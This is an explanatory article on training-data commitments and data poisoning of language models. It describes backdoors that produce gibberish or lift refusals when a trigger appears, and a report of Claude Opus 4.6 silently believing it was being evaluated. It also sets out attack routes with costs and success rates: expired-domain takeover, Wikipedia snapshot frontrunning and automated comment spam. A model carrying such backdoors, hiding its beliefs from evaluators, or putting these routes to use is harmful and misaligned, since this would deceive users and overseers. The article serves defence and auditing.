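# Committing to and auditing web-scale pretraining datasets

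## What a record of training data is meant to prove

A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers make one mostly by training it on an enormous body of writing from the web. A data record is a fixed account of that writing. It combines a commitment, a short published value that binds the developer to one exact body of text, with provenance records, which list the source, retrieval time and processing of each piece of text. Developers may want such a record to show others what went into a model. Outsiders have reason to want one because anyone who can publish a web page may be able to influence models later trained on that page.

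### Pretraining and its corpus

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The full collection of text used for it is the corpus, and one unit of the corpus, usually the text of a single web page, is a document. The developer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right token slightly more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens gives the model its grammar, its facts and much of its skill.

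The clearest view of a modern corpus comes from the few developers who publish theirs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the corpus behind a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team started with 104 snapshots of the web containing 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language removed 84.6% of these, and removing exact and near copies left 9.7 billion. Scientific papers, computer code and some smaller sources brought the pool to 9.97 billion documents and 9.31 trillion tokens. The team drew the pretraining mix from this pool, repeating the best-rated web pages up to seven times. The mix has 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, which would take a person about 123 years to view at one second each.

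Web pages supply 76.1% of those tokens, and all of these pages come from Common Crawl. This non-profit, founded in 2007, runs a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds. Its free archive holds over 300 billion pages. According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the latest crawl took two weeks and captured 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, including 767.9 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) lists nine other families of open corpora built on the same archive, and adds that the web portions of GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM also draw on it. A page that enters this archive can therefore end up in the training data of many models from different developers.

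Pretraining is not the end of the process. Olmo 3 went through a further 100 billion tokens of selected text, heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and then a stage of long documents. After that come three kinds of training that most assistants share:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers to example requests.
- Preference training shows it pairs of answers and shifts it towards the better one.
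- Reinforcement learning lets it produce its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

These stages use far less data, but they also change behaviour, and a record of the pretraining corpus does not cover them.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. A hotel chain that publishes thousands of fake reviews so that future models will recommend its hotels is poisoning a corpus.

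A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, string or situation. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes normally until a certain phrase appears and then produces gibberish, and another trained to refuse harmful requests except when the phrase follows the request. Ordinary evaluation can easily miss a backdoor because the model answers normally when the trigger is absent. An attacker may not need much text, since Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough to create the gibberish backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters (weights).

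### Hashes and commitments

A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data in a way that makes it infeasible to find other data with the same value. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the input is one word or a corpus of six trillion tokens. Changing one letter anywhere in the input changes the hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

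This makes a hash useful as a commitment, a published value that binds its author to certain data before the data is shown. Suppose a forecaster publishes the hash of a written prediction in January and the prediction itself in December. Anyone can hash the December text, and if the result matches the January hash, the forecaster did not change the prediction in between. A forecaster can append a long random string before hashing so that readers can't discover the prediction early by hashing likely ones until one matches. A developer can commit to a corpus in the same way. With a single hash of the whole corpus, every checker would have to obtain and process all of it, so practical schemes use a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single top value commits to every document below it.

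The hash will match even if the forecast is wrong. Likewise, a commitment to a poisoned corpus verifies as well as a commitment to a clean one.

### Why certify the training and not the finished weights

After training, the weights largely determine what a model does, so inspecting them seems more direct than checking the training history. An auditor who could fully read the weights could do without much of that history, but there is a mathematical reason to doubt that a full reading is always possible.

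*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications of its own and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, say in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The firm can sell this service to applicants.

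In their definition, an honest training program, Train, returns a classifier *h* that labels each input +1 or −1. The dishonest trainer instead runs Backdoor, which returns a classifier *h̃* and a key. A third program, Activate, takes any input *x* and the key and returns an input *x′* close to *x* for which *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h̃* from *h*. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

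The strength of the result depends on what the tester can see. If the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs, the construction works on any classifier. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can produce signatures that others can check but not forge. The altered classifier checks the input for a hidden valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. Otherwise it behaves like the original. As long as nobody can forge signatures, nobody without the key can find an input on which the two classifiers differ.

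A tester who holds the weights and the training data is harder to fool, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove less about this case. Their proofs cover two simple methods, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of a standard type. In the Fourier method, the data passes through randomly drawn functions before a simple classifier learns from the results. The proof for this method assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof for the network assumes the same about finding a hidden, fully connected group inside a random graph. Neither proof covers the much larger networks inside language models. Goldwasser and colleagues present this work as a proof of concept and leave the question open for other popular training methods.

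In this second construction, however, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so even a perfect record of the data would not reveal the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a remedy in which the trainer proves that it executed the whole computation correctly, with randomness that the customer supplies or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate together. They note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The remedy also requires the customer to have fixed the algorithm in advance, which a customer who is buying expertise has not done.

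Backdoors that enter through the data are in one respect weaker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can convey the trigger rule to the model only through labelled training examples. Write *V*(*x*) = 1 if input *x* counts as a trigger and 0 if not, and let *S* be the attacker's sample of inputs with their labels. If training on *S* installs a working backdoor, then anyone can build the function

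*h*<sub>*S*</sub>(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*),

where *B* checks whether the backdoor fires on *x*. This function predicts *V* as accurately as the backdoor itself works. To install the rule is thus to learn it, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the attacker's procedure and recover it. A rule too hard to learn from examples cannot enter the model by this route in the first place. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found the predicted pattern. With an easy secret rule, the attack and the reconstruction succeeded together. With a rule built on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at the level of chance.

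This offers limited reassurance, because recovering a trigger rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor. Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggered inputs, but an attacker can prevent this by making triggers rare. The theorem also does not cover training inputs that the attacker has optimised against the rule, or tampering with the randomness or the weights.

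Inspection is also difficult in practice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, long had a team working towards a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team has shifted its priorities substantially towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

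*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool that can help auditors. The method trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. Anthropic used it before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. In a test where automated auditors investigated a deliberately misaligned model, those with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the training data. But the tool describes only activity that arises while the model processes a particular input, so it may reveal nothing unusual if the auditor never supplies the input that triggers a hidden behavior.

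There is a case for auditing the training process as well as the resulting model, because an auditor can then check steps recorded during training without having to find something that someone may have hidden well.

### Three claims and four parties

"We know what this model was trained on" can mean three things. The integrity claim is that the corpus now available for inspection is the one the developer recorded. The use claim is that the developer trained the model on the recorded corpus and nothing else. The content claim is that nothing in the recorded corpus produces harmful behaviour.

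Each of these claims can be true even if the others are false. Suppose a developer commits to a corpus of one million recipe pages, trains a model, and later hands over a copy of the corpus.

- Only integrity holds if the copy matches the commitment to the last byte, but 250 of the pages carry a planted trigger and the developer also trained on a store of private emails that the record omits.
- Only use holds if the developer trained on the million recorded pages alone, planted ones included, and someone has since deleted a few pages at their owners' request, so that the copy no longer matches.
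- Only content holds if every recorded page is harmless, but someone corrected the spelling after the commitment and the developer mixed in an undeclared file of trigger examples. The model then has a backdoor that no search of the recipes will find.

Four parties are involved. The outside attacker can publish or edit web pages but has no access to anyone's machines. The dataset maintainer collects, filters and hosts the corpus. The developer trains the model, and often maintains the dataset as well. The auditor judges the developer's evidence.

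The maintainer and the developer are the parties who might violate integrity, since either may be able to change stored files after the commitment. An outside attacker whose text entered the dataset before the commitment has not violated integrity, because the hash covers that text too.

Whether the declared data was the data used in training is mainly a question about the developer, who controls the run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), which aims to make machine-learning research easier to verify, assumes a dishonest trainer that controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage. The trainer may also collude with the program that produces the evidence, but it cannot break hashes or signatures. The paper distinguishes proving that a document was part of training from proving that it was not, and simpler methods tend to fail at the second. Statistical tests can detect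 the traces that declared data leaves in a model, but a model also trained on undeclared, poisoned data could show the same traces. Even when a developer is very open, outsiders have to take some of this on trust. The training mixes that Ettinger and colleagues released are reconstructions of what their runs sampled, and repeating the larger model's run from pretraining through the long-document stage would take about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors.

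Liu and Sharma assume the verifier can be trusted, but a real auditor might be careless or favour the developer who pays for the audit. Public evidence that others can recheck gives some protection against this.

The content claim is the only one of the three that an outside attacker can defeat while everyone else is honest. The attacker needs only a page that the crawler fetches and the filters let through. A maintainer or developer can also plant documents, and the developer may then truthfully commit to the poisoned corpus.

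## How outsiders get text into a web-scale corpus

An outside attacker can't be sure that a crawler will fetch a given page or that the filters will keep it. Most research on poisoning avoided this problem by assuming an attacker who could already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways that someone with little money and no inside help could get chosen content into datasets that people use. The attacker can buy abandoned web addresses that a dataset still points to, or edit Wikipedia just before someone copies it. Later work added a third method, posting comments on other people's pages.

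### Buying expired addresses

Some datasets list only the addresses where the maintainer once found the content. Image datasets often take this form because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each entry pairs an image's address with a caption, and anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download the images, sometimes years later. Carlini and colleagues call their attack on such datasets split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the later downloader see different content at the same address.

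The attacker gains control through ordinary domain registration. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can register the name and serve any file at the old addresses. The captions are fixed in the published list, so the attacker controls only the images.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. Between 0.29% and 6.48% of each dataset was hosted on expired domains. With $1,000, an attacker could have taken over at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images according to the paper's text, or 0.01% to 0.61% according to its table. Control of 0.01% of any of these datasets cost at most $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed, but COYO-700M, which took nearly a year to collect, was already vulnerable on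 the day of its release, when 0.1% of its images could be taken over for less than $1,000.

The attack reaches only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To find out how many do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" message. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's files on their domains and those files made up at least half of that address's requests there. By this strict count, they observed over 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

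They then tested the effect on a model that matches images with text. They chose ten labels, such as "apple", and for each picked 1,000 LAION-400M images that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains that could be bought. In a local copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 with a single unrelated picture. This changed 0.00025% of the dataset per label, and the trained model gave the picture the wrong label in 60% of cases. A similar replacement made a safety filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe in 90% of cases.

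Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used this attack. They looked for domains where both the owner and the images had changed since the dataset's release. In a dataset of 3.3 million images for which they still had the originals, one domain met both conditions, and its new owner was a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 180 million images had changed. The researchers examined a few thousand of the domains involved, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious, though they could have missed a small attack because they checked only a sample.

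Publishing a hash of each file next to its address stops the substitution, because the downloader can discard any file that doesn't match. Corpora of web text are also less exposed to it. Common Crawl stores the pages, so everyone who uses a given crawl gets the text that the crawler saw, and someone who buys an expired domain can only affect later crawls.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

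Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy its live site, so dataset builders download the complete copies it publishes, called snapshots. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a snapshot. But a snapshot preserves whatever is on a page when it is copied, even if an editor removes it a minute later. An attacker who knows when a page will be copied can edit it just before then, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

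The time at which an article is copied is predictable because the copying follows a fixed routine. Snapshots of the English Wikipedia begin on the 1st and 20th of each month, and a public page shows their progress. Several programs work in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in numerical order, and their speed barely changes from one snapshot to the next. The whole run takes nearly a day, but each article is copied at about the same point in every run. The researchers could predict most articles' copying times to within roughly 30 minutes of the times they later reconstructed. The reconstructed times had an average error of up to 27 minutes.

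An attacker who allows for both errors has to edit about an hour ahead, so the edit may need to last that long. Carlini and colleagues searched 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history for the words editors use when they undo a change. About 32% of the reversions they found came more than an hour after the original edit.

An edit fails if it comes after the copy, or if it comes so early that an editor removes it first. For an edit made at the predicted time plus an adjustment *a*, the share of articles that an attacker could poison is

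*A*(*a*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ<sub>*i*∈*D*</sub> (1 − *r*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*)) · *b*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*).

Here *D* is the set of articles, *r*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) is the probability that an editor reverts the edit to article *i* before the copy, and *b*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) is 1 if the edit comes in time and 0 otherwise. The true copying time lies in an interval. The calculation uses the late end of the interval for *r* and the early end for *b*, and both choices lower the estimate of the attacker's success. With the best value of *a*, the result is 6.5% of articles.

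An attacker is unlikely to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, because the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks offenders. But the calculation allows only one attempt per article, and someone targeting a few articles could try repeatedly. Carlini and colleagues made no edits. They repeated the estimate for 35 other languages and found values from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions tend to be easier targets because their snapshots are shorter and more regular.

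The paper proposes two defences based on timing:

- **Random order.** If Wikipedia copied articles in random order, the attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place for the whole run. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. Over a 24-hour run this would protect a share of 1 − 2.5/24, or just under 90%, of articles. The figure assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to put the edit back.
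- **Delayed release.** Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before publishing it. Editors revert about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would leave a fifth as much vandalism as a five-minute one.

Both defences depend on someone noticing the edit. An attacker can choose articles that get little attention or languages with few moderators, or make changes that look correct to a human reader. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem after the researchers reported it.

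### Posting comments on other people's pages

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. If an attacker reached 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, those articles would make up about 0.004% of the corpus's billions of documents, which is still more than 100,000. Graf and colleagues studied how an attacker could add text to the ordinary web pages that make up most of the rest of the corpus. The attacker owns none of these pages but uses software to post comments on large numbers of them, and the sites then serve the comments as part of their own text.

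The researchers estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen page ends up in a training corpus. They multiplied three probabilities, each conditional on the step before:

*P*(included) = *P*(page takes comments) × *P*(comment survives text extraction) × *P*(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

For the first factor, they searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for known comment systems and found them on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced the real comments on copies of such pages with planted questions and answers averaging about 38 words. They ran the copies through the program that Dolma 3's developers used to separate a page's main text from menus and other clutter, and it kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The third factor combines three filters from Dolma 3, as shown in the table.

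| Step | Share that passes | Left from 1 million crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Souly and colleagues needed 250 planted documents for their backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13% per page, an attacker would have to try about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages to get that many into the corpus. Most of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 comments. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could easily manage this.

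The wording of the comment made little difference. Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. They also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly. These results are expected from filters that score a whole page at once, since a short comment's survival depends mostly on the rest of the page.

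The estimate comes from a simulation in which the researchers posted nothing on real websites, and the first factor is probably too high. Automated comments worked on their own test installation of WordPress, the most common platform, but many real sites have spam filters, moderators or mandatory accounts. In the paper's breakdown by platform, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. If only those pages counted, the chance of inclusion would fall to about 0.03%, and the attacker would have to try more than 800,000 pages. The other two factors depend on one crawler and one set of filters, so a company with its own crawler may get quite different numbers.

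Advertising networks also let strangers place content on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages. The slot is usually empty when a server sends out the page. The advertisement appears only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. When Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but 75.9% of the units were frames that browsers keep separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% put text in the page, but it consisted of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray computer code, none of it written by advertisers.

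Site owners can block much of the text that outsiders try to insert through comments by requiring accounts, limiting how often people can post and moderating what they write. Developers can remove comments before extracting a page's text, or filter them separately. They can also compare successive crawls and treat pages with new comments as higher risk.

### What crawlers have already collected

Several groups now publish text that seems intended for AI crawlers. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's output at over 3.6 million articles in 2024. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Common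 Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site provides a directory of its pages, which makes them easy for crawlers to find. These articles are a tiny fraction of the archive, but they could have more influence on subjects that few other people write about.

The Pravda network can also reach training corpora through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda sites. Unlike a frontrunning attack, this doesn't have to be timed to a snapshot, because a citation that editors accept will be in every later one.

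Some website owners feed bad text to crawlers as a protest against AI companies. A project called Poison Fountain offers them what it calls "a practically endless stream of poisoned training data", as Futurism reported. Owners set up their sites to send crawlers the project's deliberately flawed code and prose. Other owners run tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages to waste their time.

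In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found eight public sites serving the output of these tools and searched for them in the six Common Crawl releases from January to June 2026. The releases contained 564 distinct documents from three of the sites: 495 from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit, and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites. The one independent Poison Fountain site among the eight did not appear in the releases. An earlier Nepenthes page was also in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset built from Common Crawl.

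Filters may not block much of Poison Fountain's output. In a hand-checked sample of 322 of its documents, 68% contained invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of its code passed a standard set of filters for training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters mostly check form, so they can miss errors in content. For now, the small number of captured documents limits the threat more than filtering does. Companies that run their own crawlers don't publish what they fetch or keep, so their collections could look different.

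### Whether any model changed

A chatbot that repeats a planted claim may have retrieved it through a web search moments earlier. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by hot-dog-eating skill. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. No developer collects a corpus and trains a model on it in a day, so the chatbots almost certainly got the ranking from live search. Correcting the page or blocking it from search results can end that kind of influence without retraining the model.

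Tests of chatbots on Pravda's claims also don't show whether the answers came from training or search. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's narratives about a third of the time. A later audit put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The choice of questions may explain much of the gap between the two tests.

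DFRLab used a test that rules out search. It gave the opening sentence of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without chatbot training, and checked whether the model continued with the original text. A close match on a long passage is good evidence that the text was in the training data.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Llama's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, in English | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Most articles are too recent to test |
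| Article by the Russian state outlet RT on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", from a Russian campaign called Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No match |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Empty pages, because the text loads only in a browser | No match |
| Press release on a Chinese state documentary, on Glassbridge sites | Full text | Almost word for word |

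The Doppelgänger result shows that thousands of archived pages can leave no detectable trace in a model, perhaps because Meta's filters or its removal of duplicates kept them out. There is clear evidence that crawlers collected Pravda's text, but this test can't show that a model learned it, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared. Even a model that can recite an article may not repeat its claims when asked about the subject.

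There is evidence that Chinese state media, which has a far larger presence online, has changed models' answers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. More than 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from the state articles 3% to 10% of the time, so their developers had probably trained on some of this text.

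The researchers then continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an older open model, on scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other state news on the same topics and dates, and random Chinese web pages, moved the answers in the same direction but by less. The experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed any commercial model, because the articles were concentrated in a single round of training after ordinary pretraining.

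The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Waight and colleagues asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English, and human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Chinese text unrelated to the state could explain part of this difference. The researchers think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, but warn that governments now have a reason to pursue it deliberately.

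At least one developer has responded by filtering its data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions, and filtered Russian-language pages on topics where Russian law suppresses opposing views. Propaganda spreads well beyond the sites that first publish it, so filtering by topic can catch pages that blocking domains misses. In the Chinese data, only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so blocking those domains would have missed most of them.

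## How many planted documents it takes to change a model

Souly and colleagues found that for at least one simple backdoor, an attacker needs to plant about the same number of documents whatever the size of the corpus. Researchers used to measure the effort of poisoning a corpus as a percentage of its text. If an attacker needed a fixed percentage, larger corpora would be harder to poison because the attacker would have to plant more text. It is less clear whether such a backdoor would still work in a finished assistant, since developers keep training a model after pretraining ends.

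### Poisoning a fixed share of the text

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested which effects of poisoned pretraining data last after a model is turned into a chatbot. The researchers pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were planted, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data. They tested four planted behaviours in separate models.

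| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after the later training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers were gibberish |
| Repeat the prompt, which may hold confidential text | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |
| Favour one product or one false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

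For the gibberish backdoor, they also lowered the share of poisoned tokens in tenfold steps. The backdoor still worked clearly at 0.001%, or one million tokens out of 100 billion.

Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could control 0.1% of a pretraining corpus. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they sampled from, so an attacker who edited 6.5% of Wikipedia would control up to 0.27% of that corpus, but Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of newer corpora.

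The experiment could not show whether the percentage or the amount of planted text mattered. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was one million tokens in each case. In practice, developers train larger models on more text.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford held the number of planted documents fixed while increasing the size of the corpus. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, giving eight set-ups that ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They tested each set-up with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents and repeated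 each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, then

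perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> · *p*<sub>2</sub> · ... · *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>.

A perplexity of 100 means the typical token had a probability of about 1 in 100. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text.

With 250 or 500 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens.

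| Parameters | Training tokens (20 per parameter) | Share made up by 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share of planted documents falls by a factor of more than 20 from the top row to the bottom, but the attack worked about equally well. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution, but the amount of clean text also made little difference in runs that kept the model size the same and used half or twice the usual data. The backdoor also appeared after the model had seen a similar number of planted documents in each run, most clearly in the runs with 500.

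### What a fixed number means for attackers and defenders

An attacker who needed 0.1% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would have to plant 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents of the length used in this experiment. At Graf and colleagues' success rate of 0.13% per page, the attacker would have to try about 2.7 billion pages, even if one comment could hold a whole document. That is more pages than Common Crawl captured in its latest crawl. On the same assumptions, an attacker who needed only 250 documents would have to try about 190,000 pages.

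If the number of planted documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows, a larger corpus is easier to poison, because the developer collects text from more places that an attacker can reach. Adding clean text doesn't help much, and filtering helps only if it catches nearly every planted document. If an attacker gets 25,000 documents into the crawl and a filter removes 99% of them, 250 remain, and they are hard to find among billions of others.

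The figure of 250 is specific to this backdoor and these training runs. No one has shown that it holds for a corpus of several trillion tokens.

### Spacing, timing and fading

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied other factors by resuming the training of Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published saved copies from throughout its training. In these experiments, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour.

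In experiments where the planted share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, attack success rates were similar for models that had seen the same number of planted examples, whatever the share.

The spacing of the planted examples had a smaller effect. At each training step, a model processes one batch of data and adjusts its weights. Souly and colleagues made planted examples 10%, 25% or 50% of a poisoned batch, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The attack needed more examples in total when they were packed densely into batches. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate weight adjustments to learn the behaviour, and dense packing spreads the same number of examples over fewer adjustments. A few hundred documents scattered through a web corpus would rarely share a batch, so dense packing would not hinder a real attacker.

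The model learned the backdoor about equally quickly at different stages of pretraining. The team took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, from halfway and from near the end, and trained each on batches made up entirely of planted examples. With the size of the weight adjustments held equal, all three reached a high success rate after four batches, even though the latest copy had already seen about four times as much clean text as the earliest.

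Timing does affect how long a backdoor has to last. Further training on clean text alone lowered the success rate slowly. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took many more steps than the one before. Clean training also made the backdoor in that run more precise. At first the model sometimes switched language after strings that merely resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident. Models that all started near 100% lost the backdoor at different speeds depending on how the planted examples had been spaced, but three cases were too few to show a pattern.

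### Fine-tuning, and exceptions to the rule

The number of planted examples also decided success in fine-tuning, where datasets are far smaller. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They then fitted a formula to the results. With *n* training examples in total and *β* planted ones,

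success rate = 0.86 · *n*<sup>−0.86<sup>*β*</sup></sup>.

Solving for *β* shows that the number of planted examples needed for a given success rate grows extremely slowly, with log log *n*. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds ln(5/3) / ln(1/0.86), or between three and four, planted examples. The exact formula deserves little weight, since Souly and colleagues warn that many other curves would fit about as well. In a second model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed also depended little on dataset size. Reaching an 80% success rate for the language switch took 50 to 90 planted examples at all three dataset sizes from 1,000 to 100,000.

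Other training settings had more effect than the amount of clean data. On 1,000 examples, the number of planted examples needed to change GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight adjustment) to a sixteenth. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed over 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of planted examples mattered, rather than their share. However, its backdoor, which made an agent take a harmful action, never took hold with fewer than 750 planted examples.

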